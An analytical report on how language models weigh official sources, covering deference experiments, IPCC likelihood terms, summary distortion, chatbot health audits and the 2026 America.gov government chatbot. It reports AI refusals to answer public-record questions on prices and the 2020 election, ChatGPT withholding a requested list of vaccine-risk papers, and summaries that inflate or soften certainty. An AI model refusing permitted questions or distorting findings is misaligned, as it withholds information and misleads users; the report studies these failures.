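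A speaker's authority also depends on the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models on obscure New Age statements that people in 24 countries had rated as more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve comparisons and the two speakers about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the models favoured the scientist in ten of the twelve comparisons.

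Guan found a similar limit on how far models defer to a good track record. In a fictional village, one forecaster had predicted the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Five of the six models gave natural explanations of local events 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them. For explanations involving spirits, the advantage was less than 6 points. The study used only two statements of each kind and eight pairs of explanations, but it suggests that models do not defer to science on every subject. This limit would offer little protection against the CDC's autism page, because a health agency has authority on vaccine safety.

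### Knowing that a source is unreliable and acting on it

A better test of excessive deference is to tell a model how reliable a source has been. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models conflicting reports from two observers, one of whom had been right 7 times out of 8 and the other 4. They swapped the records and measured how much each model's choices changed. If a model relied entirely on the records, its choices would change by 100 points.

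The models were much better at recognising which observer had the better record than at using that information. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable observer every time, but the swap changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. It changed Grok 4.3's choices by 73 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, and did not change Qwen3.8-27B's. The gap between the two OpenAI models also shows that a result for one model may be a poor guide to its successor's behaviour.

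Some models follow a source even when told it is worthless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which a Gemma model and a Qwen model received hints on multiple-choice questions, along with the hint-giver's stated accuracy. Both moved towards the hinted answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, and even when it was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out.

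Models have to judge a source's reliability for themselves when the prompt does not state it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.089 between how far a source moved a model and how reliable the source was. The correlation with the models' own ratings of the sources was higher, at 0.46. The models therefore misjudged many sources and did not make full use of their own judgments. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at using the reliability of sources.

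Prompts can narrow this gap in some models. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before Qwen3.5-27B made its choice, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence, with the facts organised by source, raised it to 64. A slightly newer model of the same size reached 65, but a smaller one hardly changed. Preferences for familiar names may be harder to change. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences among real-world sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple prompts often failed to override them.

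A developer who wanted to apply such a rule to official pages would also need to supply the records, including any that show who ordered a change like the one to the autism page.

### A real agency and a claim that models already reject

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four of the claims were clearly false, including one that preservatives in childhood vaccines cause autism by disrupting brain development. The researchers then presented each model with an opposing claim from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to an official WHO policy statement. The supposed evidence ranged from a 24-person pilot study to a large randomised trial that three laboratories had replicated.

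Qi and Lerman found that models were nearly immune to persuasion on the false claims. However, their measure makes the strongest attempts look weaker than they were. It divides the change in a model's rating by the authority of the source multiplied by the quality of the evidence, each scored from 1 to 4. A two-point change scores 2 if it follows a Reddit user's pilot study, but only 0.125 if it follows a WHO statement about a randomised trial.

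In the paper's appendix, the average change under the WHO label is 1 to 2 points for the false claims. That could move a model from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", a noticeable loss of confidence but not a reversal. The vaccine results varied by model. Qwen3.5-9B never moved, whatever the source or evidence. Llama-3.3-70B always moved further for the more authoritative source when the evidence was weak. Some movement would be reasonable if the WHO had in fact announced a replicated trial.

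The claim was also much more extreme than the CDC's new text, which said only that studies had not ruled out a link. A model could reject the story about preservatives and still accept the milder statement. Qi and Lerman generally found that models were more easily persuaded by claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. This suggests that an official label may influence models most when the claim is worded cautiously enough to sound reasonable.

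Trivia experiments cannot show how models would treat such a page, because the effect of a label depends on how strong the other evidence is. A model that is 92% sure of a trivia answer should change it when the source with a likelihood ratio of 19 disagrees. A model that is 99% sure that vaccines do not cause autism should still be 84% sure after the same source disagrees. A model that often reverses its trivia answers may therefore still behave sensibly on vaccines.

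Strong evidence in the training data does not guarantee that a model will resist. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, the note led OLMo-3.1 to change Barack Obama's year of birth from 1961 to 1959, although the correct year must appear very often in its training text. But a birth year is an isolated fact, whereas on vaccines and autism a model can also draw on large studies, explanations of why the suspicion arose and statements from other medical bodies. Its developer may also have trained it specifically on health questions.

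Tests with invented sources are even less informative about this case. Schuster and colleagues deliberately removed all prior evidence, so their ranking shows what models do when two answers differ in almost nothing but the label. An invented agency also has no past position to contradict, whereas a model that defers to the CDC could favour either the old or the new version of its page.

A more direct experiment would show models the old and new CDC texts under the agency's name, under another name and with no name. Telling the models who ordered the change in some trials but not in others would test whether they give less weight to an official statement when they have good reason to.

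## Reporting an assessment, endorsing it and defending it

An assistant that includes an official finding in an answer can report what the agency states, assert the finding as true, or argue for it against a user who doubts it. A reader may draw quite different conclusions from each. The experiments on source labels mostly measured which answer a model preferred, so their results can't be used to distinguish these acts.

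### Three answers about glaciers

Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, the IPCC's summary of physical climate science for policymakers, concluded that human influence is "very likely the main driver" of glaciers' worldwide retreat since the 1990s. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "main driver" means responsible for more than half of the change. An assistant could use this finding in three ways when a user asks why glaciers are shrinking:

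- *Reporting.* "The IPCC concluded in 2021 that human influence is very likely the main driver of glacier retreat since the 1990s."
- *Endorsing.* "Glaciers are very likely shrinking mainly because of human influence."
- *Defending*, if the user objects that glaciers were shrinking before anyone drove a car. "Many were. But between the late 19th century and the 2010s, the sun and volcanoes changed the global temperature by about 0.1°C at most, while human activity raised it by about 1.1°C."

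The assistant's report of the finding would be accurate even if the IPCC were wrong, and the user can check it against the document. But the user asked about glaciers rather than the IPCC, so if the assistant adds nothing, most people will assume it accepts the finding, just as they assume that a friend who answers "the forecast is for rain" expects rain.

By endorsing the finding, the assistant takes responsibility for it. The user may infer that the assistant has grounds beyond the IPCC's word, when it may have none. The oncologist in Lackey's example wrongly gives this impression when she passes on a colleague's diagnosis as if it were her own.

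The defence may lead the user to think that this argument is what convinced the scientists, when it is only part of the case. Glaciers take decades to respond to warming, so comparing temperatures cannot settle how much of their recent retreat people caused. The answer also omits that the IPCC rates its range for natural warming only as "likely", a much weaker term than "very likely".

### The IPCC's terms for confidence and likelihood

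Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. It is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%. *Likelihood* does express a probability, which authors can base on statistics, models or expert judgment. Allan and colleagues use the upper part of the likelihood scale as follows:

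| Term | Probability | Example from the 2021 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | The upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Human influence is the main driver of that warming |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Human influence is the main driver of glacier retreat since the 1990s |
| Likely | 66–100% | Rain and snowfall over land have increased since 1950 |

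Authors may also state a finding as plain fact if the evidence is overwhelming. Allan and colleagues did so when they called it "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

If IPCC authors rate 100 findings as "likely", up to 34 of them could turn out to be false without the authors having misjudged anything. An assistant that leaves out "likely" presents all 100 as established, and readers may later blame the IPCC for a certainty it never expressed.

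The terms also distinguish neighbouring findings. In the paragraph about glaciers, Allan and colleagues say that human influence has very likely contributed to surface melting in Greenland, which is a weaker claim than saying it was the main driver. For Antarctic ice loss, they find only limited evidence of human influence, with medium agreement. A natural summary such as "Humans are melting the world's ice" hides these differences.

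Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people may interpret words such as "likely" differently depending on how serious the outcome seems, so an assistant that repeats these terms should also give the percentages. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the uncertainty framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

An assistant should also copy the rating from the document rather than estimate it. *ClimateX* (2023) introduced a test of whether models can tell how much confidence IPCC authors placed in a statement. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) used the same test and found that too much reasoning made models' confidence judgments worse.

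### How AI summaries change findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a limit on whom it covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and omitted the doses and the time limit.

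The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's headline figure, that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, is the increase over the original abstracts. Most models overgeneralised more when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee reported that Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, twice that of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

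The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. But the specialists were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

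The evidence sometimes supports a broad conclusion, but broad conclusions do affect readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which do not specify how many patients they apply to. Laypeople judged such statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still, which may help explain why models write this way.

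These measures suit individual studies better than official assessments, which already make general claims in the present tense. For an assessment, the greater danger is a change in how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* by having models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the model's judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did.

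When five models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the expressed certainty in 38–64% of cases. When they rewrote findings as news, the highest rate rose to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it, but some larger models did not follow this pattern. In the news task, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of findings sound more certain and about 20% less certain, while GPT-5.4 made 15% sound more certain and 31% less certain.

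Weakening a finding is no safer than strengthening it. Philip Cooney's edits to the federal climate plan weakened findings, as did most of GPT-5.4's changes. A reader who finds a surprisingly cautious sentence in an AI summary cannot tell whether an official or the model softened it.

Errors can also build up when one summary is based on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Models distorted a smaller share of claims, 15–25%, when they worked on whole abstracts, but they then increased certainty at least three times as often as they decreased it.

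Nobody has found a setting that reliably prevents this. Lowering the randomness of the models' output led to fewer broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but it made certainty shift more often in Belem and colleagues' study. Telling models to preserve the meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported cut the rate in the news task from 64% to 42%. An assistant that has retrieved an IPCC report has the simpler option of quoting the few words that state the rating.

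### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and an assistant answers that the CDC says studies have not ruled out a link while the American Academy of Pediatrics says there is none. The assistant describes both positions accurately, but its answer suggests an even dispute. It leaves out the large studies that found no link and the fact that a politician ordered the CDC's statement.

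The same format would suit a question about how much human influence has contributed to Antarctica's loss of ice, because the IPCC itself found limited evidence. An assistant therefore has to judge the evidence, at least roughly, before deciding how to arrange the answer. It cannot avoid false balance by always choosing a side or by counting the organisations on each side.

### Audits of deployed assistants

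The best-known recent audit, now mainly of historical interest, dates from February 2025, when researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), which announced the results in *BMJ Open*, raters looked for false balance as well as errors. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic by this standard and 19.6% highly so.

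These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary users, because the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines, perhaps because developers had prepared for that subject or the training text contained many good explanations of it.

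A smaller audit from the same month supports the result on vaccines. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026) analysed eight conversations about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes several cancers. The chatbots were ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a medical chatbot. Many of the questions came from a scale that psychologists use to measure belief in vaccine conspiracies. The responses contained no fabricated information and were always neutral or favourable to vaccination.

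Laily judged accuracy partly by agreement with vaccine guidelines and treated the CDC and the WHO as examples of credible sources, which was reasonable in February 2025. An auditor who applied the same criteria to autism today could mark a chatbot down for contradicting the CDC's rewritten page. Audits of chatbots' deference to an agency therefore need a standard that does not depend on that agency.

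A more recent test comes from the University of Pennsylvania, in a state that had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases by early October 2026. In *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, Ross (2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and cited the CDC's advice on two doses. It also said that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, eleven months after the CDC had abandoned that position. ChatGPT therefore appears to have followed the CDC on the schedule but not on autism, as it should under a sensible rule of deference. However, the test was informal, and Ross does not specify which version of ChatGPT the researchers used or how often they repeated each question.

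The Pennsylvania researchers also tried to get help with refusing the vaccine. When they asked for important papers on its health risks, ChatGPT said it would separate real adverse effects from discredited findings, but then listed no papers. Ross counts this as resisting a trap. But ChatGPT also failed to answer the question, since the vaccine does have some rare side effects. It mentioned one, seizures caused by fever, when the researchers asked how to persuade a sceptical relative.

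Audits on other subjects suggest that quality still varies between products. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of questions about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 4 of 11 answers each from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Copilot, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. In *CLINB* (2025), experts worked with a model's draft answers to real users' questions about climate. The resulting answers averaged 4.8 references, compared with 9.2 in the models' own answers.

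The answer may also depend on who is asking. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that the partisan balance of answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shifted when the models' memory identified the user as a Republican, although the audit did not focus on climate or vaccines.

### Chatbots and written material on HPV vaccination

Audits assess what chatbots say, but not whether it changes people's minds. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the HPV vaccine or might not have had it. At the start, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

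The researchers divided the parents into four groups. One group received nothing. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words from their own country's health authority, such as the CDC. The other two talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least three minutes. The researchers instructed both chatbots to encourage vaccination and gave them each parent's main reason for hesitating. One chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and the other kept its messages to three sentences.

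Compared with no message, the official text initially raised parents' intentions by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), the standard chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official text still had a detectable effect, of 0.17. None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

The 45-day result is weaker evidence that the text beat the chatbots, because it compares the text with no message. Only 893 parents gave their intentions at that point, and more parents had dropped out of the chatbot groups from the beginning. Newer models might also argue better than GPT-4o. On the other hand, the trial forced everyone in the text group to spend three minutes on a page that many would have skimmed. Sehgal raised this point himself, according to TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI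 chatbots provide public health info?*

Other trials have been more favourable to chatbots. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, American parents who talked to GPT-4 Turbo showed a larger rise in their intention to vaccinate than parents who read a CDC brochure. But they also spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured the effect in the same session. Hou (2025) tested a chatbot through Chinese schools in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. Parents with two weeks of access were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters than parents who got no intervention. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the three-country trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test."

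There is similar evidence on climate. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) found that a personalised chatbot corrected some mistaken beliefs about climate action among 1,201 people already concerned about the climate. It also cites two earlier studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change.

These trials show that a chatbot can move people towards a conclusion that someone else has chosen for it. In the three-country trial, the researchers put that conclusion in a line of the chatbot's instructions and could have replaced it with another. Agency specialists wrote the official text whose effect lasted longest. If a political appointee rewrote the CDC's HPV page, the new text might influence parents for just as long.

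### Whether an assistant should argue for an official position

A user who doubts an assessment usually has a reason, and repeating the agency's conclusion does not address that reason. This matters more as trust declines. TechTarget cites a survey in which the share of Americans who trust the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about half between 2022 and 2025. Someone who distrusts the agency may still accept a Danish study of autism, or a clear explanation of why many children show the first signs of autism at about the age they are vaccinated. An argument also gives the user premises to check, unlike an appeal to authority.

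The main argument against having an assistant defend an assessment is that an advocate has settled on a conclusion before looking at the evidence. ChatGPT's failure to list papers on the risks of the measles vaccine shows how this can backfire, because a suspicious parent could easily take the omission for concealment. The problem is worse for a popular assistant than for a single doctor, because the assistant may repeat a bad argument to millions of people.

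Official positions also include more than scientific findings. An assistant with a duty to defend them would have argued for the teachers' union's telework advice in the CDC's 2021 school guidance as though it were epidemiology. After November 2025 it would have argued that vaccines might cause autism, and a capable model could have argued this more persuasively than the CDC did on its web page.

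These objections apply to defending a position because it is official. They apply much less to explaining the evidence for a finding when a user doubts it, provided the assistant keeps the calibrated terms and admits what the user has right. Psychological techniques need more caution than evidence because they can work equally well for a false claim. For the sceptical relative, ChatGPT suggested a "regret test", which asks people to imagine how they would feel if they skipped the vaccine and the child then became seriously ill. A campaigner against vaccines could use the same test by asking people to imagine that the injection injured the child.

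An assistant that only reports what agencies state, with clear attribution, can still mislead people. A developer might prefer this approach because the company takes no side and every sentence can be accurate. For example, "According to the CDC, studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism" is accurate, but a parent who asked about vaccines will reasonably assume that the assistant chose the CDC's statement because it was a good answer. Böhm's experiment with the rewritten page suggests that attribution does little to keep the parent from believing a false claim.

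Adding the pediatricians' view would turn the misleading report into false balance. To correct the impression, the assistant has to add that large studies found no link and that the CDC cited no new study, which means endorsing a conclusion. Attribution works better when the assistant has no independent evidence, as with last week's count of measles cases. It can then name the agency and the date of the figure, and let the user decide how far to trust it.

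## America.gov, an assistant limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers the public's questions using about 29,000 government websites. It follows official-only sourcing, a design rule that restricts an assistant's answers to what is in government documents. Most of the agencies that publish those documents report to the president, but several of the chatbot's first answers contradicted him.

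### The launch and the executive order

*Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's promise that "every answer comes from official government websites" and includes links to them. The site also stated that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers, but that does not cover the White House, whose National Design Studio built the chatbot. President Trump created the studio in August 2025 to improve the "usability and aesthetics" of federal services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The General Services Administration, which manages buildings and technology for other agencies, operates the site.

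Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who leads the studio, said that Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power America.gov. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its part in a blog post. The site did not prominently name its models.

Trump signed Executive Order 14432 at the launch of America.gov. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), a blog post on that week's federal notices, quotes the order's description of the site as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government". The order directs agencies to connect their larger online services to Login.gov, the government's sign-in system. Section 2(e) states that the AI used with the site will be accurate, reliable and transparent. "Accurate" is ambiguous for a chatbot limited to official sources, because it can summarize a false page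 accurately and still give the user a false answer.

### The first two days

Journalists immediately compared the chatbot's answers with Trump's recent claims. In the table below, the answers on groceries, vaccines, farms and drugs come from Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026). Those on inflation and the election come from *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report published in The Straits Times.

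| Subject | Trump's claim | America.gov's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery prices | They have "come way down" since Joe Biden was in office | Official prices "have not fallen sharply since January 2025" |
| Childhood vaccines | The United States was "requiring 72 jabs" | It does not require 72 shots. The CDC issues guidance to clinicians, and combination vaccines reduce the number of injections |
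| Farms | "Tens of thousands" of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden | There were 139 Chapter 12 farm bankruptcies in 2023 |
| Prescription drugs | Americans pay the lowest prices in the world | Official US data do not show this |
| Inflation | The "worst inflation" ever occurred under Biden | Official consumer price data do not show this |
| 2020 election | Trump won | Federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome" |

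These answers hold up well, though some are narrower than they look. The figure of 139 covers only one year of Biden's term and only Chapter 12 bankruptcies, which are reserved for family farmers and fishermen, so it leaves out farms that filed under other chapters. It is still far too low to fit with "tens of thousands". The vaccine answer, as Legum describes it, does not mention that states require certain vaccines for school.

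The refusals began the same day. According to an Associated Press report relayed by Stan, the chatbot started declining "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Scribner reported at 12:46 p.m. Washington time that the chatbot had stopped answering some of them. Legum found that it answered the question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning but refused it that afternoon. By the evening it was answering such questions again.

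On Tuesday, AFP asked the chatbot whether there was widespread voter fraud in the 2020 election. When AFP asked again on Wednesday, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The chatbot still rejected the claim about record inflation that day.

CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale asked the White House to comment on the contradictions, and Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reported its response on Tuesday afternoon. In the statement, which AFP also quotes, the White House promised that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to offer "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The statement did not explain the refusals. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings.

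Some refusals were defensible because the midterm elections were five weeks away, and a government chatbot that commented on candidates could amount to campaigning at public expense. The site's FAQ page ruled out "campaign or party information". But grocery prices are a monthly statistic, and the result of the 2020 election is public record. Refusing to answer questions about them kept official information from users without making the chatbot any less partisan.

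### The health questions and Kennedy's case for AI

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, written for CBS News, physician and epidemiologist Céline Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some answers right and others wrong. The health answers cited agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs, including the CDC.

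America.gov can give a wrong health answer because the model misreads a sound page, for example by giving the wrong age for a second dose, or because it accurately summarises a page that is wrong. A better model would fix the misreading but would still repeat the page's errors. An auditor should therefore check each answer against both the linked page and the medical evidence. An answer that followed the first paragraph of the CDC's autism page, for example, could pass the first check but would fail the second.

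On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said it would free them from "medical tyranny" because public officials could no longer dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. For example, he suggested that someone told to get vaccinated to protect a grandmother might learn from AI that the vaccine does not prevent infection or transmission.

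Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, answered that AI aggregates the medical literature, so users are "actually getting" medical expertise. He said of Kennedy, "He wants AI to mimic what he says" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, 2026). Emily Hilliard, a spokeswoman for Kennedy's department, replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of AI. She said Kennedy wanted people to use it to understand their own health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors.

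Some of Kennedy's allies complained instead about the summit's sponsorships. Sponsors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, paid up to $300,000 each, and many received speaking slots alongside senior health officials. Robert Malone, who recently served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called the event "classic pay-to-play".

Kennedy has a point that patients benefit from being able to check what officials tell them. A general assistant can provide that check, as ChatGPT did in the University of Pennsylvania's test when it rejected a link between the measles vaccine and autism. Because America.gov uses only official sources, a patient who doubts the CDC will mostly get the CDC's view again, or that of another agency under the same secretary. Emanuel's reply also applies better to general assistants than to America.gov, because much of the medical expertise he describes lies outside government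 websites.

An official chatbot may also be unusually persuasive. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes recent research suggesting that people may place more trust in conversational AI, and that attributing false claims to authoritative sources can make people more willing to share them. America.gov combines a conversational style with the government's name. Users can check its answers by following the links, but if an official page contains an error, it will seem to confirm an answer that repeats the error.

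### Which official records survive a change of leaders

Using only official sources works well for questions that the government settles by its own decision. The State Department sets the passport fee, so its website is the best source for it. The rule also keeps out forum posts and fake journal articles such as the "bixonimania" papers. But whether a vaccine causes autism does not depend on what any department decides. America.gov answers both kinds of question in the same chat box with the same kind of link, so users get no sign that they should defer much less to the answer about vaccines.

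*Statistics* held up best in the first two days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes grocery prices every month by a fixed method, regardless of what politicians say, and many economists would notice an unexplained change. The figures are still exposed to political pressure, since Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. But falsifying decades of connected prices would be much harder than rewriting a paragraph about autism.

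Older documents that nobody has removed can also contradict current leaders. Some official findings on the 2020 election come from Trump's first term. In December 2020 his attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Stan relays a smaller example, in which an answer about the Pentagon used the name Department of Defense instead of Trump's new one, the Department of War. The old name may have come from an outdated official page or from the model's training.

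Answers like these deserve extra weight because they go against the interests of the people who control the source. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by AFP, said initial analyses similarly found that the chatbot's answers on immigration and elections generally rested on evidence from government records, even when those records contradicted the administration.

Rewritten pages get no such protection. A strict official-only assistant cannot cite the American Academy of Pediatrics against the CDC's autism page, because the academy is a private body. It might still be able to use PubMed, the National Institutes of Health's public database, which has abstracts of medical studies from around the world. If it treated those abstracts as official information, it could tell a parent about the large Danish studies that found no link between vaccines and autism. An assistant that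 accepted only an agency's own statements could not, although both could truthfully claim to use only government websites.

When documents are removed, an assistant limited to official sources can use only the federal copies and data that remain. The homeowner in Norfolk could still get a good answer about the local sea level from NOAA's tide-gauge records, but the assistant could not use the Climate.us copy of the Fifth National Climate Assessment or cite the outside scientists' review of the Energy Department's 2025 climate report.

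The phrase "official data do not show" also becomes less informative when agencies remove material. On drug prices it was a fair correction, because Trump had made a claim about the whole world that the government's figures did not support. But the phrase would also be true if an agency had stopped collecting the figures or taken them offline. An assistant should say whether official sources contradict a claim, do not address it, or addressed it on a page that is no longer online.

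### Who controls the answers

Three decisions largely determine what an official-only assistant can tell its users:

- *The page.* An agency's leaders decide what its website states, as Kennedy did with the autism page.
- *The list of permitted sources.* If the operator leaves out a website, the assistant can truthfully report that it found no official answer.
- *The refused topics.* The operator can keep the assistant from answering even when the page is accurate and easy to find.

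On America.gov, officials who work under the president decide what federal pages say, which sources the assistant uses and what it refuses to answer. With a general assistant, the government controls only its own pages, and a company decides the sources and refusals. That arrangement has its own dangers, but the government and the company would both have to act to suppress a finding completely.

Refusing a topic, like silencing an agency, does less damage than giving a false answer, and is also easier for users to notice. Users who read that the chatbot does not discuss past elections can look up the result elsewhere, but they may see no reason to do so if they get a misleading summary instead.

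The operator can also write answers itself. Stan relays a TechCrunch report that users who typed "play Minecraft" received a bureaucratic version of the video game's closing poem, with the player renamed a "constituent". The joke was deliberate and harmless, but it shows that the developers could attach prepared text to a chosen request, despite the promise that every answer came from official websites.

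Public plans since the launch have focused on services. In FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (5 November 2026), the studio's chief information officer, Mary Bati, describes a second phase built around Login.gov. Some people should be able to apply for passports through the site from December 2026, and the vast majority of Americans by the end of 2027. Bati stresses that the White House, the studio and GSA "don't own" these functions, because the State Department will still decide who gets a passport.

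Responsibility for an answer in the chat box is harder to assign. If America.gov gives a parent bad advice about a vaccine, the CDC may have written the page, the studio may have chosen it as a source, and a Google model may have summarised it, so the CDC, the studio and Google could each blame another. The problem also becomes more important as the site adds services, since people who come to renew a passport may also ask about their child's vaccinations.

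### What journalists' spot checks cannot establish

Reporters showed that the chatbot could contradict the president and that it later refused to answer some of the same questions. Legum concluded that the administration had censored it. That is plausible, but language models often respond differently to the same question, and a safety filter may block a question one time and allow it the next.

If the chatbot refused the grocery question at random 30% of the time, a reporter who asked it in the morning, afternoon and evening would see an answer, a refusal and another answer with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 15%. Legum's sequence could therefore have occurred without anyone changing the settings.

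Chance is a worse explanation for the reports taken together, because several news organisations saw answers change to refusals within about a day. The reply about "political commentary or analysis of past elections" also reads like a rule that somebody wrote. Most likely, someone tightened a filter on Tuesday and then loosened part of it. The studio, GSA or the companies that supply the models could have done this. The published answers cannot show which of them acted, or whether anyone at the White House asked for it.

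The choice of questions also limits the tests. Legum tested claims by Trump that were false or exaggerated, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have done perfectly. A test for political bias needs true and false claims from politicians of both parties. Gounder's 37 questions can reveal serious errors but cannot give a precise error rate. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, an observed error rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

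A link also doesn't prove that an answer came from the linked page. Gemini and Grok learned a great deal about elections and vaccines in training, and either model could write an answer from that training and then find a page to support it. Testers could check for this by asking about details that an agency has recently changed. If an answer gives the old version but links to a page with the new one, the model probably relied on its training instead of the official source.

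A better audit would ask the same questions in the same words, perhaps 20 times each, every day from several places. It would save every answer and a copy of each linked page, so that auditors could tell whether an answer changed because of the page or because of something in the chatbot. Bati says the chatbot is constantly changing, so a result from September may not describe the version people use in December.

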